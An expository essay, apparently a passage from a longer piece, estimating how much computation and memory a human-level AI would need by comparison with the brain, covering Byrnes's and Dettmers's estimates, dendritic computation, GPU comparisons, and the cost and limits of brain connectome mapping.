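Two estimates based on the brain's communication capacity give very different answers. Christiano loosely compared the brain with the V100 chip and found that its communication was no better than the chip's, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike through a synapse as one step along a connection in a network, and estimated that the brain performs 2×10¹³ to 6×10¹⁴ steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers could do 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second, so the group estimated 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷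 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate. Applying the supercomputer ratio to the brain is especially doubtful, because evolution may not have balanced computation and communication the way computer engineers did.

### Byrnes's lower figure

Byrnes lowers the mechanistic estimate. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, because the higher number comes partly from assuming that every neuron has as many connections as the large neurons of the cortex. He also prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1. His range is therefore 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses each second. He allows 1 FLOP for each, and cites a theory in which much of what happens on a neuron's branches amounts to simple logical operations, which would take even less computation.

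He would then divide by something like 100 to allow for the computation saved by running an algorithm directly, as in his comparison with the pocket calculator, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate the console perfectly struggled to get full speed from a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, but looser imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

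Dividing by 100 would lower the range to 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s. Byrnes doesn't rely on this reduction and keeps his upper limit of 10¹⁴. That is wise, because the people who imitated the console could see whether a game looked right and knew what the processor's instructions did. Nobody knows the equivalent facts about the brain, so a developer could make this reduction only after discovering how the cortex works. Byrnes accepts this condition, since he asks how much computation a human-level AI would need about three years after the method for building one becomes widely known.

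### How much information a brain stores

A computer must also hold what the AI has learned. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, or roughly 10¹¹ bits.

He reasoned from GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that it would fit into 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it contains 100 times as much vocabulary, grammar, gossip and general knowledge as any person. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte. He thinks at least 10% of the cortex mainly stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes. This roughly matches what someone would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years.

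The factor of 100 is a guess, and the estimate depends directly on it. If GPT-3 contained only as much knowledge as one person has, the same reasoning would give 1,000 gigabytes.

Ten gigabytes spread across 10¹⁴ synapses is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes gives two reasons why the brain might need so many synapses for so little information. Synapses take part in calculations as well as storing information, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses. And each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas a program can store the method once and apply it everywhere.

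In 2024 Byrnes published two corrections. First, he raised his limit to about 100 gigabytes, or 10¹² bits, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Even well compressed, that much text takes about 3 gigabytes. Second, he had not distinguished what a brain knows from the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to track a huge number of tentative ideas, nearly all of them wrong, in case the evidence starts to favour one. A program that had finished learning could discard these ideas, but a human-level AI has to keep learning new work. Byrnes guesses that updating such ideas matters less than 1% of the time.

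### Would a gaming PC be enough?

In January 2023 Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of the time could run a human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. He kept both figures after the corrections.

His example was a PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, which does 8.3×10¹³ FLOP/s, close to his upper limit for the brain. The card can read its memory at about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could go through 10 gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second. He thinks this is very likely fast enough for human-speed thought.

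The corrected figure of 100 gigabytes exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, so most of the AI's knowledge would have to be stored in the PC's slower main memory. This may not matter if the AI needs only a little of its knowledge at a time. Byrnes notes that people often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests that most of what they know is inactive at any moment. Some language models already work similarly. The OpenAI model, for example, uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

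He worries most that AI researchers will miss some important principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with far more computation. He also acknowledges that his reasoning about memory could be confused, in which case a human-level AI might need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory (a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes).

### Memory may run out before arithmetic does

Memory has already limited brain simulations. Carlsmith reports that when Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, storing all the synapse strengths would have taken 10,000 terabytes. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the network's wiring at every time step.

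A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that the gaming PC's memory would also be too slow. A graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers, because it can then use each number many times after fetching it. A single brain-like network would use most of its connection strengths only once per fetch. At about one byte per operation, 10¹⁴ operations a second would require 10¹⁴ bytes a second from memory. The RTX 4090 can supply 10¹², so the network would need about 100 cards. Most pairs of neurons in the brain also have no connection between them, and a card that treats the missing connections as zeros and multiplies them anyway would need more like 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

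Byrnes answers that the AI doesn't need to copy the brain's connections one by one, since it can store the same knowledge much more compactly. The commenter replies that compact storage takes more computation to use. A highly compressed model may have to use all of its parameters for every answer, while a larger, sparser one can use only the few that are relevant. On this view, the brain's enormous number of synapses keeps its computation low.

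Byrnes tested this idea with a rough comparison. Running GPT-3 forwards and then backwards, as in one step of training, takes about 3×10¹¹ FLOP. If the language areas are a tenth of the cortex and a thought takes 0.3 seconds, they use about 3×10¹² FLOP per thought at his upper limit for the brain's computation. So GPT-3 appears to use about a tenth as much computation as the brain, even though it is the more compact of the two. The comparison assumes that one pass through GPT-3 achieves about as much as a human thought. Anyone who thinks a human thought achieves far more will reject it, and Byrnes accepts that reasonable people can disagree.

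The limit on reading speed affects a single AI on a home computer more than a company's data centre. A data centre can run many copies of the same model at once and fetch each parameter once for all of them. The saving shrinks if every copy keeps learning separately, because their parameters then diverge.

We can compare these requirements with two Nvidia products on sale in 2026. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, has 32 gigabytes of memory and reads it at about 1,800 gigabytes a second. The B200, a data-centre chip, does about 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, has about 180 gigabytes and reads it at about 8,000 gigabytes a second. The FLOP/s figures are for 32-bit numbers on the RTX 5090 and 16-bit numbers on the B200, so the gap at equal precision is smaller. The table gives the number of each product needed to meet each requirement separately, assuming that they run at full speed.

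| Requirement | Amount | RTX 5090 cards | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic** | | | |
| Mechanistic method, low end | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Moravec's figure, and the lower revision of the mechanistic estimate | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1 | 0.05 |
| Best guess from the four methods | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10 | 0.5 |
| Mechanistic method, high end | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 50 |
| Visual cortex and communication estimates, high ends | 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3,000 | 150 |
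| Neural networks of the retina, high end | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1 million | 50,000 |
| Energy limit, at one erased bit per FLOP | 7×10²¹ FLOP/s | 70 million | 3.5 million |
| **Memory size** | | | |
| Learned information, first estimate | 10 gigabytes | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Learned information, corrected estimate | 100 gigabytes | 3 | 0.6 |
| One byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses | 100 terabytes | 3,100 | 560 |
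| **Memory reading speed** | | | |
| One byte for each of 10¹⁴ operations a second | 100 terabytes a second | 56 | 13 |

One B200 chip has about twice the arithmetic speed of Carlsmith's best guess for the brain. But if the AI needs a separate byte for each synapse, storing those bytes would take about 560 of these chips for 10¹⁴ synapses, or about 5,600 for 10¹⁵. That would rule out a gaming PC, though the largest AI companies already have far more chips than this.

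## Biological complexity that the estimates may leave out

The best guess of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain relies on a simplified model in which spikes pass through synapses, each neuron combines its inputs and either fires or doesn't, and learning adjusts the synapses. Real brain cells do much more than this, and if thinking depends on these other processes, a machine might need far more computation. Carlsmith's range goes up to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so it already allows for a hundredfold increase.

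He also points out that a process can matter a great deal to thought and still take little computation to model. For example, a single number for alertness could change how an entire simulated brain behaves. A process raises the estimate only if it is important and takes a lot of computation to model.

### Computation inside dendrites

A large neuron in the cortex has thousands of synapses along its dendrites. These branches contain channels that open when the local voltage rises, and the dendrites can produce their own spikes. The simplest models leave this out and treat dendrites as cables that carry every signal to the cell body. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during sleep, and ten times as often during exploration. Spikes use a lot of energy, so dendritic spikes probably serve some function.

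One possible use is logic. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, describes dendrites that respond less to a strong input than to a moderate one. This lets them react to either of two signals but not to both together, which a single unit in an ordinary artificial network can't do. Another possible use is recognising patterns. *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2016) showed that a model neuron with several thousand synapses on active dendrites could recognise hundreds of separate patterns of activity, even with a lot of noise.

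These abilities don't have to add much computation. Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith and now runs Anthropic, suggested that the neuron's shape limits how much they add. Dendrites form a tree, so the number of places where signals combine can't exceed the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each and then applies a 10-FLOP rule to decide its output, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If ten dendritic branches each apply such a rule first, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with a separate rule for every input, the total is only about 11 times the original.

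But this compares models that process every input at every time step. The estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, and a dendrite may need updating much more often. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a simulated human neuron could produce about 25 independent dendritic spikes at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron. If each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons had 25 such branches, and each branch took 11 FLOP every millisecond, the total would be about 3×10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is 30 times the best guess but still within the range. With 100 branches per neuron, the total would be about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

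### A deep network that imitates one neuron

The best-known evidence for a much higher computing requirement comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who first released their work in 2019 and published it in 2021. They used a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, one of the brain's larger cells. They fed random spikes into the model's synapses and recorded its response. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the model's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond from the incoming spikes alone.

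Their successful network was a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights to a moving window of recent inputs. It had seven layers with 128 channels each and explained 94.6% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. Given a random millisecond with a spike and another without, it assigned a higher spike probability to the first about 99% of the time.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which open fully only if the right chemical arrives while the local voltage is already raised. They stay open for a relatively long time, so inputs that arrive close together on a branch can strengthen one another. With the NMDA effect removed, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the simulated neuron.

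Carlsmith estimated how much computation the seven-layer network needs. Its first layer takes about 5.7 million multiplications (1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 channels), and the other six layers take about 3.4 million. With an addition for each multiplication, the network needs roughly 20 million FLOP for every millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2×10²¹ FLOP/s, about two million times his best guess.

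There are several reasons to doubt this total. Most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, and typically have only about four short dendrites. It makes little sense to assume that each needs as much computation as a large cortical cell. The network also had to match exact voltages and spike times, a level of precision the brain may not need. In earlier work by Poirazi and Mel, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a simulated pyramidal neuron's output, but *Dendrites and Efficiency* notes that such studies predicted firing rates averaged over time.

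The network's size also partly reflects its design. A convolutional network has no memory, so it must reprocess recent inputs every millisecond. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a model with internal memory that fades at different speeds, more like the real cell. It matched a detailed layer 5 neuron with a few thousand parameters, whereas the convolutional network needed millions. With 5,000 parameters per neuron, each used for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the whole brain would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This conversion is rough, but it shows that a better choice of model can lower the estimate by about three orders of magnitude without losing anything the larger network captured.

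A system can also take a lot of computation to imitate without doing that much useful work itself. Carlsmith notes that forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's job. Beniaguev's team suggested the better test of trying to teach a real pyramidal neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that one neuron could do it.

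Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, trained a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two groups and to tell two noisy patterns apart. These are tasks for a perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The simulated cell could do such tasks, but that doesn't show it could do what a deep network does.

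A more direct approach is to build networks from complicated neurons and measure what the complexity adds. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) does this with the leaky-memory model, varying the memory inside each neuron separately from the number of neurons. If a few complicated neurons could perform as well as many simple ones, that would be much stronger evidence for hidden computation than the difficulty of imitating a neuron.

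### Dettmers's estimate

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers reached a similar total, 1.075×10²¹ FLOP/s, in 2015. He argued that older estimates had multiplied synapses by firing rates and ignored dendritic spikes. He thought that, with those spikes included, a single neuron resembled a small convolutional network. He called his figure a lower bound because it omitted proteins, genes and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). He concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century.

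Almost all of his total comes from the cerebellum's Purkinje cells. There are only about 100 million of them, but he modeled each one with 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites. He represented each cell's dendrites as a filter, a block of 10 × 1,000 × 5 weights, and its input as 100,000 × 5 numbers. Applying all 50,000 weights at each of the 500,000 input positions takes 2.5×10¹⁰ multiplications. Including one addition per multiplication doubles this to 5×10¹⁰ operations per cell. Repeating these 200 times a second in 100 million cells takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, almost exactly his total.

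The convolution is the weakest step. A convolutional network applies its filter repeatedly at different positions, but a synapse sits at one place on one branch and doesn't interact separately with every part of the dendritic tree. If each synapse instead takes one multiplication and one addition at each of the five time steps, the total falls by a factor of 50,000, to 2×10¹⁶. Dettmers knew that standard simulations model how charge spreads with a method that needs far less computation. He preferred convolution because researchers know how to train it, but this doesn't show that the brain performs all those operations.

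The five time steps are also doubtful. Dettmers based them on the roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds people take to recognise an object, which he converted into frames of video. But signals take that long to pass through many brain regions, so the figure doesn't indicate how long one neuron retains its inputs. His repetition rate of 200 a second would be far too high for an average neuron, though it is less of a problem here because Purkinje cells are unusually active.

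His total is within a factor of two of the one based on Beniaguev's work, but they don't confirm each other. The total based on Beniaguev's work treats every neuron as a large cortical cell, while his comes from a computationally demanding model of a few cells in the cerebellum. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also gives a reason to leave out much of the cerebellum. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum mainly compensates for how slowly signals travel between neurons, and a computer wouldn't have that problem.

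### Chemical messengers, glia and gap junctions

Neurons also release neuromodulators, chemicals that change how groups of cells respond. Some are neuropeptides, fairly large molecules that spread through the space between cells. Neuromodulators matter to thought and behaviour because they can change the firing of individual neurons and reorganise whole circuits. But they usually act slowly and on many cells at once. Carlsmith cites an estimate that releasing one packet of neuropeptide takes several hundred spikes. For oxytocin, each cell releases about one packet every few seconds.

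Glia may be a more serious omission. The brain has about one glial cell for every neuron, and researchers long thought they mostly provided support. The strongest evidence that they also process information concerns astrocytes, glial cells whose thin arms wrap around synapses. In zebrafish, astrocytes add up evidence that the fish's actions aren't working and help it change its behaviour. Some astrocytes respond to nearby neurons within about 120 milliseconds, and they can detect activity at a single synapse. Most of their known signals take seconds, though, and a model that needed only one state for each astrocyte would take little extra compute. The extra compute becomes significant only if each synapse needs its own astrocyte state.

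Gap junctions are channels that connect two cells directly, so that electric charge can flow from one to the other. They help neighbouring neurons fire together. Unlike the chemical signals, they are fast and work continuously. Still, the calculation is simple:

current = conductance × (voltage of cell 1 − voltage of cell 2)

A simulation can model a gap junction with one subtraction and one multiplication, then add the result to one cell's voltage and subtract it from the other's. In the mammalian cortex, gap junctions mostly connect inhibitory neurons, which are a minority of the neurons there.

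The table gives a rough estimate of the computation each of these would require, under assumptions meant to be generous. The last row covers the chemistry inside cells, which is discussed below.

| Process | Assumption | Added FLOP/s | New total compared with 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropeptides | Every neuron releases a packet every 3 seconds, at 1,000 FLOP each | 3×10¹³ | 1.03 times |
| Gap junctions | Ten for every neuron, at 4 FLOP per millisecond | 4×10¹⁵ | 5 times |
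| Astrocytes | A separate state at each of 10¹⁴ synapses, updated ten times a second at 10 FLOP | 10¹⁶ | 11 times |
| Chemistry inside neurons | A million operations per neuron per second | 10¹⁷ | about 100 times |

### Genes, proteins and lasting memories

Some lasting memories depend on new proteins. Activity at a synapse can trigger a chain of chemical reactions that reaches the cell's nucleus and switches on genes. The cell then makes proteins that can strengthen the synapse or help build a new one. Drugs that block protein production can stop animals from forming long-term memories, so this process matters for a system that has to keep learning.

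The chemistry inside neurons is slow, which suggests that simulating it needs little arithmetic. Neuroscientists call gene activity rapid when it starts within minutes, so a simulation could recalculate it thousands of times less often than the neuron's voltage. The total still depends on what counts as an operation. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla's suggestion that chemistry performs about a million "computations" per second in each neuron, which gives the 10¹⁷ in the table. Another estimate treats proteins as separate processors and reaches 10²¹. That is surely too high, since most proteins do routine work and a model needs only their effect on the signals between cells.

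Slow processes can add more to a simulation's memory needs than to its computation, because a computer has to store a variable even when it rarely changes. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed in 2016 that each synapse contains several linked variables that change at different speeds. This could help synapses both learn and retain what they've learned, which is hard because making a synapse easier to change also makes it lose old memories sooner. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that such synapses need 2 to 30 times as much computation as those with a single variable. In one experiment, adding 30 variables to each synapse made the program take only 1.5 to 2 times as long. But at one byte per variable, 30 extra variables for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take 3,000 terabytes, the memory of about 17,000 B200 chips.

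### Quantum computation in neurons

A few scientists have suggested that neurons use quantum effects to compute. The best-known proposal, from the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, places these effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. If it were right, an ordinary computer might need an enormous number of operations to reproduce what the brain does.

The standard objection to quantum computation in the brain is that the brain is too warm and crowded. Quantum computation needs delicate states, which collisions with surrounding molecules destroy. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 1999 that such states in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons take about a thousandth of a second or longer to respond, which is at least ten billion times as long. Supporters of the idea dispute his assumptions, but nobody has shown that the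 brain uses quantum computation to think.

### Running the algorithm or simulating the cell

The main reply to all these higher estimates is that running an algorithm takes much less computation than simulating the device that runs it. One neuron that helps locusts jump away from approaching objects seems to calculate logarithms, add and multiply, using the electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body. A program can do the same calculation in a few operations, whereas simulating the electric currents in that cell would take at least a million FLOP per second.

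The Super Nintendo, Byrnes's 3-megahertz example in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, shows how quickly the cost rises with accuracy. The imitations that ran on 25-megahertz PCs needed special fixes for some games and didn't always get every pixel right. Near-perfect accuracy took a PC about 120 times as fast. Another program simulated every transistor in very old arcade games. In 2011, even the fastest PC couldn't run *Pong*, a game from 1972, at full speed that way. (Clock speeds are only a rough guide, because newer processors do more in each cycle.)

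Researchers can avoid some of the computation needed to simulate neurons without understanding the brain's algorithm. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* trained artificial networks to imitate detailed simulations of neurons. The networks ran more than a thousand times faster than the original simulation for a circuit of 50 cells, and were predicted to run 100,000 times faster for 5,000 cells. They only had to copy how each cell responds to its inputs, so the researchers didn't need to work out what the circuit was for.

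The hardware needed for a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces how a brain works internally, depends heavily on how much biological detail the developer keeps. A fairly simple emulation that updates 10¹⁵ synapses a thousand times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That is 10,000 H100 chips at full speed, or 40,000 at a more realistic quarter of full speed. Participants at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation mostly thought the right level of detail lay between a network of spiking neurons and a model of the cell's chemistry. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that the chemical model would need 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or ten billion H100s at full speed.

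Byrnes thinks one gaming card would probably be enough. His upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he sets before applying a further hundredfold reduction for running the algorithm directly, is 100,000 times lower than the requirement of the simple emulation. A factor of 100 comes from assuming a tenth as many synapses and a tenth as many FLOP per update. The other factor of 1,000 arises because the emulation updates every synapse each millisecond, while he counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, about once a second at most. His limit could therefore be too low if anything important happens at a synapse between spikes. Lingering NMDA currents and slow chemistry are reasons to think it might, although a model could perhaps summarise them with little computation.

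The larger savings require someone to understand the algorithm. Dettmers thought it arrogant to expect a more efficient algorithm than the brain's when nobody knows how the brain learns. He agreed that AI doesn't have to copy every biological detail, but asked how researchers would know which details they could leave out.

A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters shows how easy it is to leave out biological detail that matters. The neurons produce a rhythm that controls the stomach muscles. Fairly simple models reproduce the rhythm well, and very different settings give almost the same result. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that the biological detail also helps the animal change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models can't do. A researcher who tested only the steady rhythm would miss this and conclude that most of the detail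 was unnecessary.

Byrnes says the first human-level AI might contain a lot of needless detail, as an overly faithful brain simulation would. He thinks this is unlikely to keep computing requirements high for long, because within about three years of the method becoming widely known, somebody would work out which parts mattered and write a leaner version. That seems reasonable, since researchers could remove one detail at a time from a working system and test whether it still performed as well. But they would first have to get the detailed version working.

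## Inferring the brain's software from its wiring

A developer who hoped to get a detailed copy of a brain working and then remove the unnecessary parts would need to start from a connectome, a map of the brain's connections. How useful such a map would be depends on what someone wants from the brain.

The easiest aim is to find the principle by which the cortex learns and write a program that learns the same way. The program wouldn't have to simulate any neurons. Copying a generic brain is harder, because every important part has to be there and work with the others. The builders could combine data from many people, since the result wouldn't have to match any one of them. Copying a particular person's brain is the hardest, because that person's memories and habits depend on details that differ from one brain to the next.

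*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which goes through the same internal steps as the original brain, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the memory or report that it was missing.

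### From tissue to wiring diagram

To map a brain, researchers first fill it with chemicals that hold its structure in place, which kills the animal. They cut the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), stain them with heavy metals to make the cell membranes visible, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's outgoing signals, are only about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers usually want each pixel to cover 10 to 20 nanometres.

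Software then lines up the images and traces every neuron from one slice to the next. Even a very low error rate per slice makes a long axon hard to trace correctly. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 slices if each is 20 nanometres thick. If the software loses the axon once in 10,000 slices on average, it has less than a 1% chance of tracing the whole axon correctly. At one error in 100,000 slices, the chance is still only about 61%, and some human axons are much longer, running from the cortex to the lower spine.

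People therefore have to proofread the result, rejoining neurons that the software has split and separating those it has merged. When researchers first imaged a whole adult fly brain in 2018, they traced 120 neurons as a trial, which took an average of 11.2 hours each. The FlyWire project later mapped the same brain in 33 person-years, with about 19 minutes of proofreading per neuron. Mouse neurons are much larger and have many more branches. Schons says in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that proofreading one can take 40 hours or more.

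Two recent methods address this problem. PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, learned what real neurons look like from thousands of corrected ones, and it rejects implausible connections before a person has to check them. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

The other method, expansion microscopy, makes the neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies. The polymer then swells and moves everything inside it farther apart. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish details less than about 250 nanometres apart. If the tissue swells 16-fold in every direction, the same kind of microscope can distinguish details that were about 20 nanometres apart in the original tissue.

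Light microscopes can also show colour, so researchers can use dyes to mark particular proteins, whereas electron microscope images show a neuron's shape but very little of its chemistry. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, makes each neuron produce its own mixture of up to 18 marker proteins. If each protein is either present or absent, that allows 262,144 combinations. A mouse has far more neurons than that, but two neighbours would rarely have the same mixture, and the tracing software could recognise a neuron again even after losing it for a few slices. In a test on a small piece of mouse brain, the marker proteins made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

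### What a whole brain would cost

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recent work on zebrafish larvae has brought this down to roughly $100. The table shows what mapping larger brains would cost at that price, and how much raw image data it would produce at a resolution of 10 nanometres. An exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes, or a million terabytes, and a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes.

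| Animal | Neurons | Raw images | Cost at $100 a neuron | State of the map in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 300 | 4–12 terabytes | $30,000 | About ten complete |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | About 160 terabytes | $10 million | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | 80 terabytes | $14 million | Complete for both sexes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 exabyte | $7 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly not proofread |
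| Human | 86 billion | 2–2.8 zettabytes | $8.6 trillion | One cubic millimetre, very little proofread |

The human sample contained about 16,000 cells, and its first release included only 104 that people had fully checked.

A map of the brain's wiring would take up much less space than the images used to make it. The best estimate for the human neocortex is 164 trillion synapses. Suppose each one needs 100 bits, with 37 to identify the neuron on the other side and the rest for the synapse's strength, type and position. The whole list then comes to about 2 petabytes, or 2×10¹⁵ bytes. The raw images would take about 10²¹ bytes, about 500,000 times as much, because they record all the membrane along the way. A large data centre could easily store the finished map, but producing it would be difficult.

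For the mouse, Schons cites a 2023 study by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. It estimated that imaging would cost $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for five years, and that human proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years. If PATHFINDER can cut the proofreading 80-fold across a whole brain, which nobody has tried, proofreading would cost $90–260 million. Schons now expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars, and later ones tens of millions.

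In the same essay, however, Schons puts the current cost of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000, or $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. The low estimate depends on automating nearly all of this work.

He multiplies the mouse estimate by about a thousand to get roughly $100 billion for the first human connectome. That is a little over $1 a neuron, about a hundredth of the best current price, which is for much smaller neurons. At current speeds, imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

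### From wiring to activity

A finished connectome would show which neurons connect and how many synapses join them. It wouldn't show how excitable each neuron is, and it would give only a rough idea of how strong each synapse is. A very simple model neuron shows why this matters:

firing rate = gain × (synapse strength × input − threshold)

Suppose the map somehow reveals that the synapse strength is 2, and the input is 10. A neuron with a gain of 1 and a threshold of 10 fires at a rate of 10, and so does a neuron with a gain of 2 and a threshold of 15. If the input rises to 12, the rates become 14 and 18. Two neurons with the same wiring and the same response to one input can therefore respond differently to another.

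Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) found a way around this for part of the fly's visual system by assuming they knew what that part was for. They combined maps from two electron microscope datasets and used data on gene activity to work out which synapses excite and which inhibit. The fly's visual system consists of small circuits repeated in columns, so they could extend the map of a small region to about 45,000 neurons in 721 columns. They left the unknown properties of each cell type, including how quickly it responds and how strongly it affects each of the other types, as adjustable numbers.

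Then they trained the network to detect motion. They showed it scenes from the animated film *Sintel*, converted into the hexagonal grid of a fly's eye, and adjusted the unknown numbers until a decoder could read the direction and speed of movement from the network's activity. Although they never trained it to match recordings from real flies, its neurons reproduced well-known properties of the real ones. Some responded to brightening and others to darkening, and the types known as T4 and T5 preferred particular directions of motion. The match became much worse when the researchers changed the wiring or mislabeled the excitatory and inhibitory synapses, so it depended heavily on the connectome.

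Wiring alone had achieved less. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes quotes a history of neuroscience that describes two competing models of how such circuits detect movement, one based on a weevil and the other on a rabbit. Their supporters had argued for more than fifty years. A 2017 connectome of a motion-detecting circuit in the fly, which included which synapses excite and which inhibit, didn't settle the argument. (Byrnes notes that he hadn't checked the history's sources.)

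The method Lappalainen's team used worked well where biologists already had a good idea of what the circuit does. Sharing the same settings among neurons of the same type across hundreds of columns also helped, because it left few numbers to find. The cortex might offer the same advantage if it is as uniform as Byrnes thinks, but nobody can say precisely what task to train a model of a piece of cortex to do.

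Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar tested how much a connectome reveals in general in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They built artificial "teacher" networks to stand in for brains and gave each one a "student" with identical connections and connection strengths. The student had to learn the properties of the individual neurons, such as their gains. Students that learned the teacher's task often had quite different internal activity from the teacher. So even a perfect wiring map and the right task together could be too little to determine a network's activity.

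When the students also had to match the recorded activity of a small number of the teacher's neurons, the activity of their other neurons tended to match the teacher's too. The number of recordings needed depended on how complicated the overall pattern of activity was, not simply on how many neurons the network had. This is encouraging for emulating large brains, since researchers can't record most of their neurons. However, the students were built with the right type of model and the exact strength of every synapse, neither of which researchers have for a real connectome.

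The same ambiguity affects models built without a connectome. The Blue Brain Project modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great biological detail. It had no complete wiring map, so it placed synapses where the branches of neurons came close together and then removed enough of them to match measured densities. The activity resembled recordings from real animals in several respects. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that many combinations of settings could give the same match, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model had the right mechanisms.

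### Forty years with the worm's connectome

People who doubt that wiring reveals much usually cite the worm *C. elegans*. It has only 300 neurons and its connectome was published in 1986, yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation of it. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

The worm is hard to model for several reasons. Most of its neurons are thought to signal with voltages that rise and fall smoothly rather than with spikes, so a model has to get the size of each signal right as well as its timing. Researchers have directly measured the electrical properties of only a few of these cells, and the builders of OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, had to borrow many values from other species. The worm's genes also encode more than 300 neuropeptides, whose signals don't appear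 in a wiring diagram.

An experiment by Francesco Randi and colleagues shows how much a wiring diagram can miss. They switched on neurons in the worm's head with light, one after another, and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes you wouldn't predict from the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals outside the synapses.

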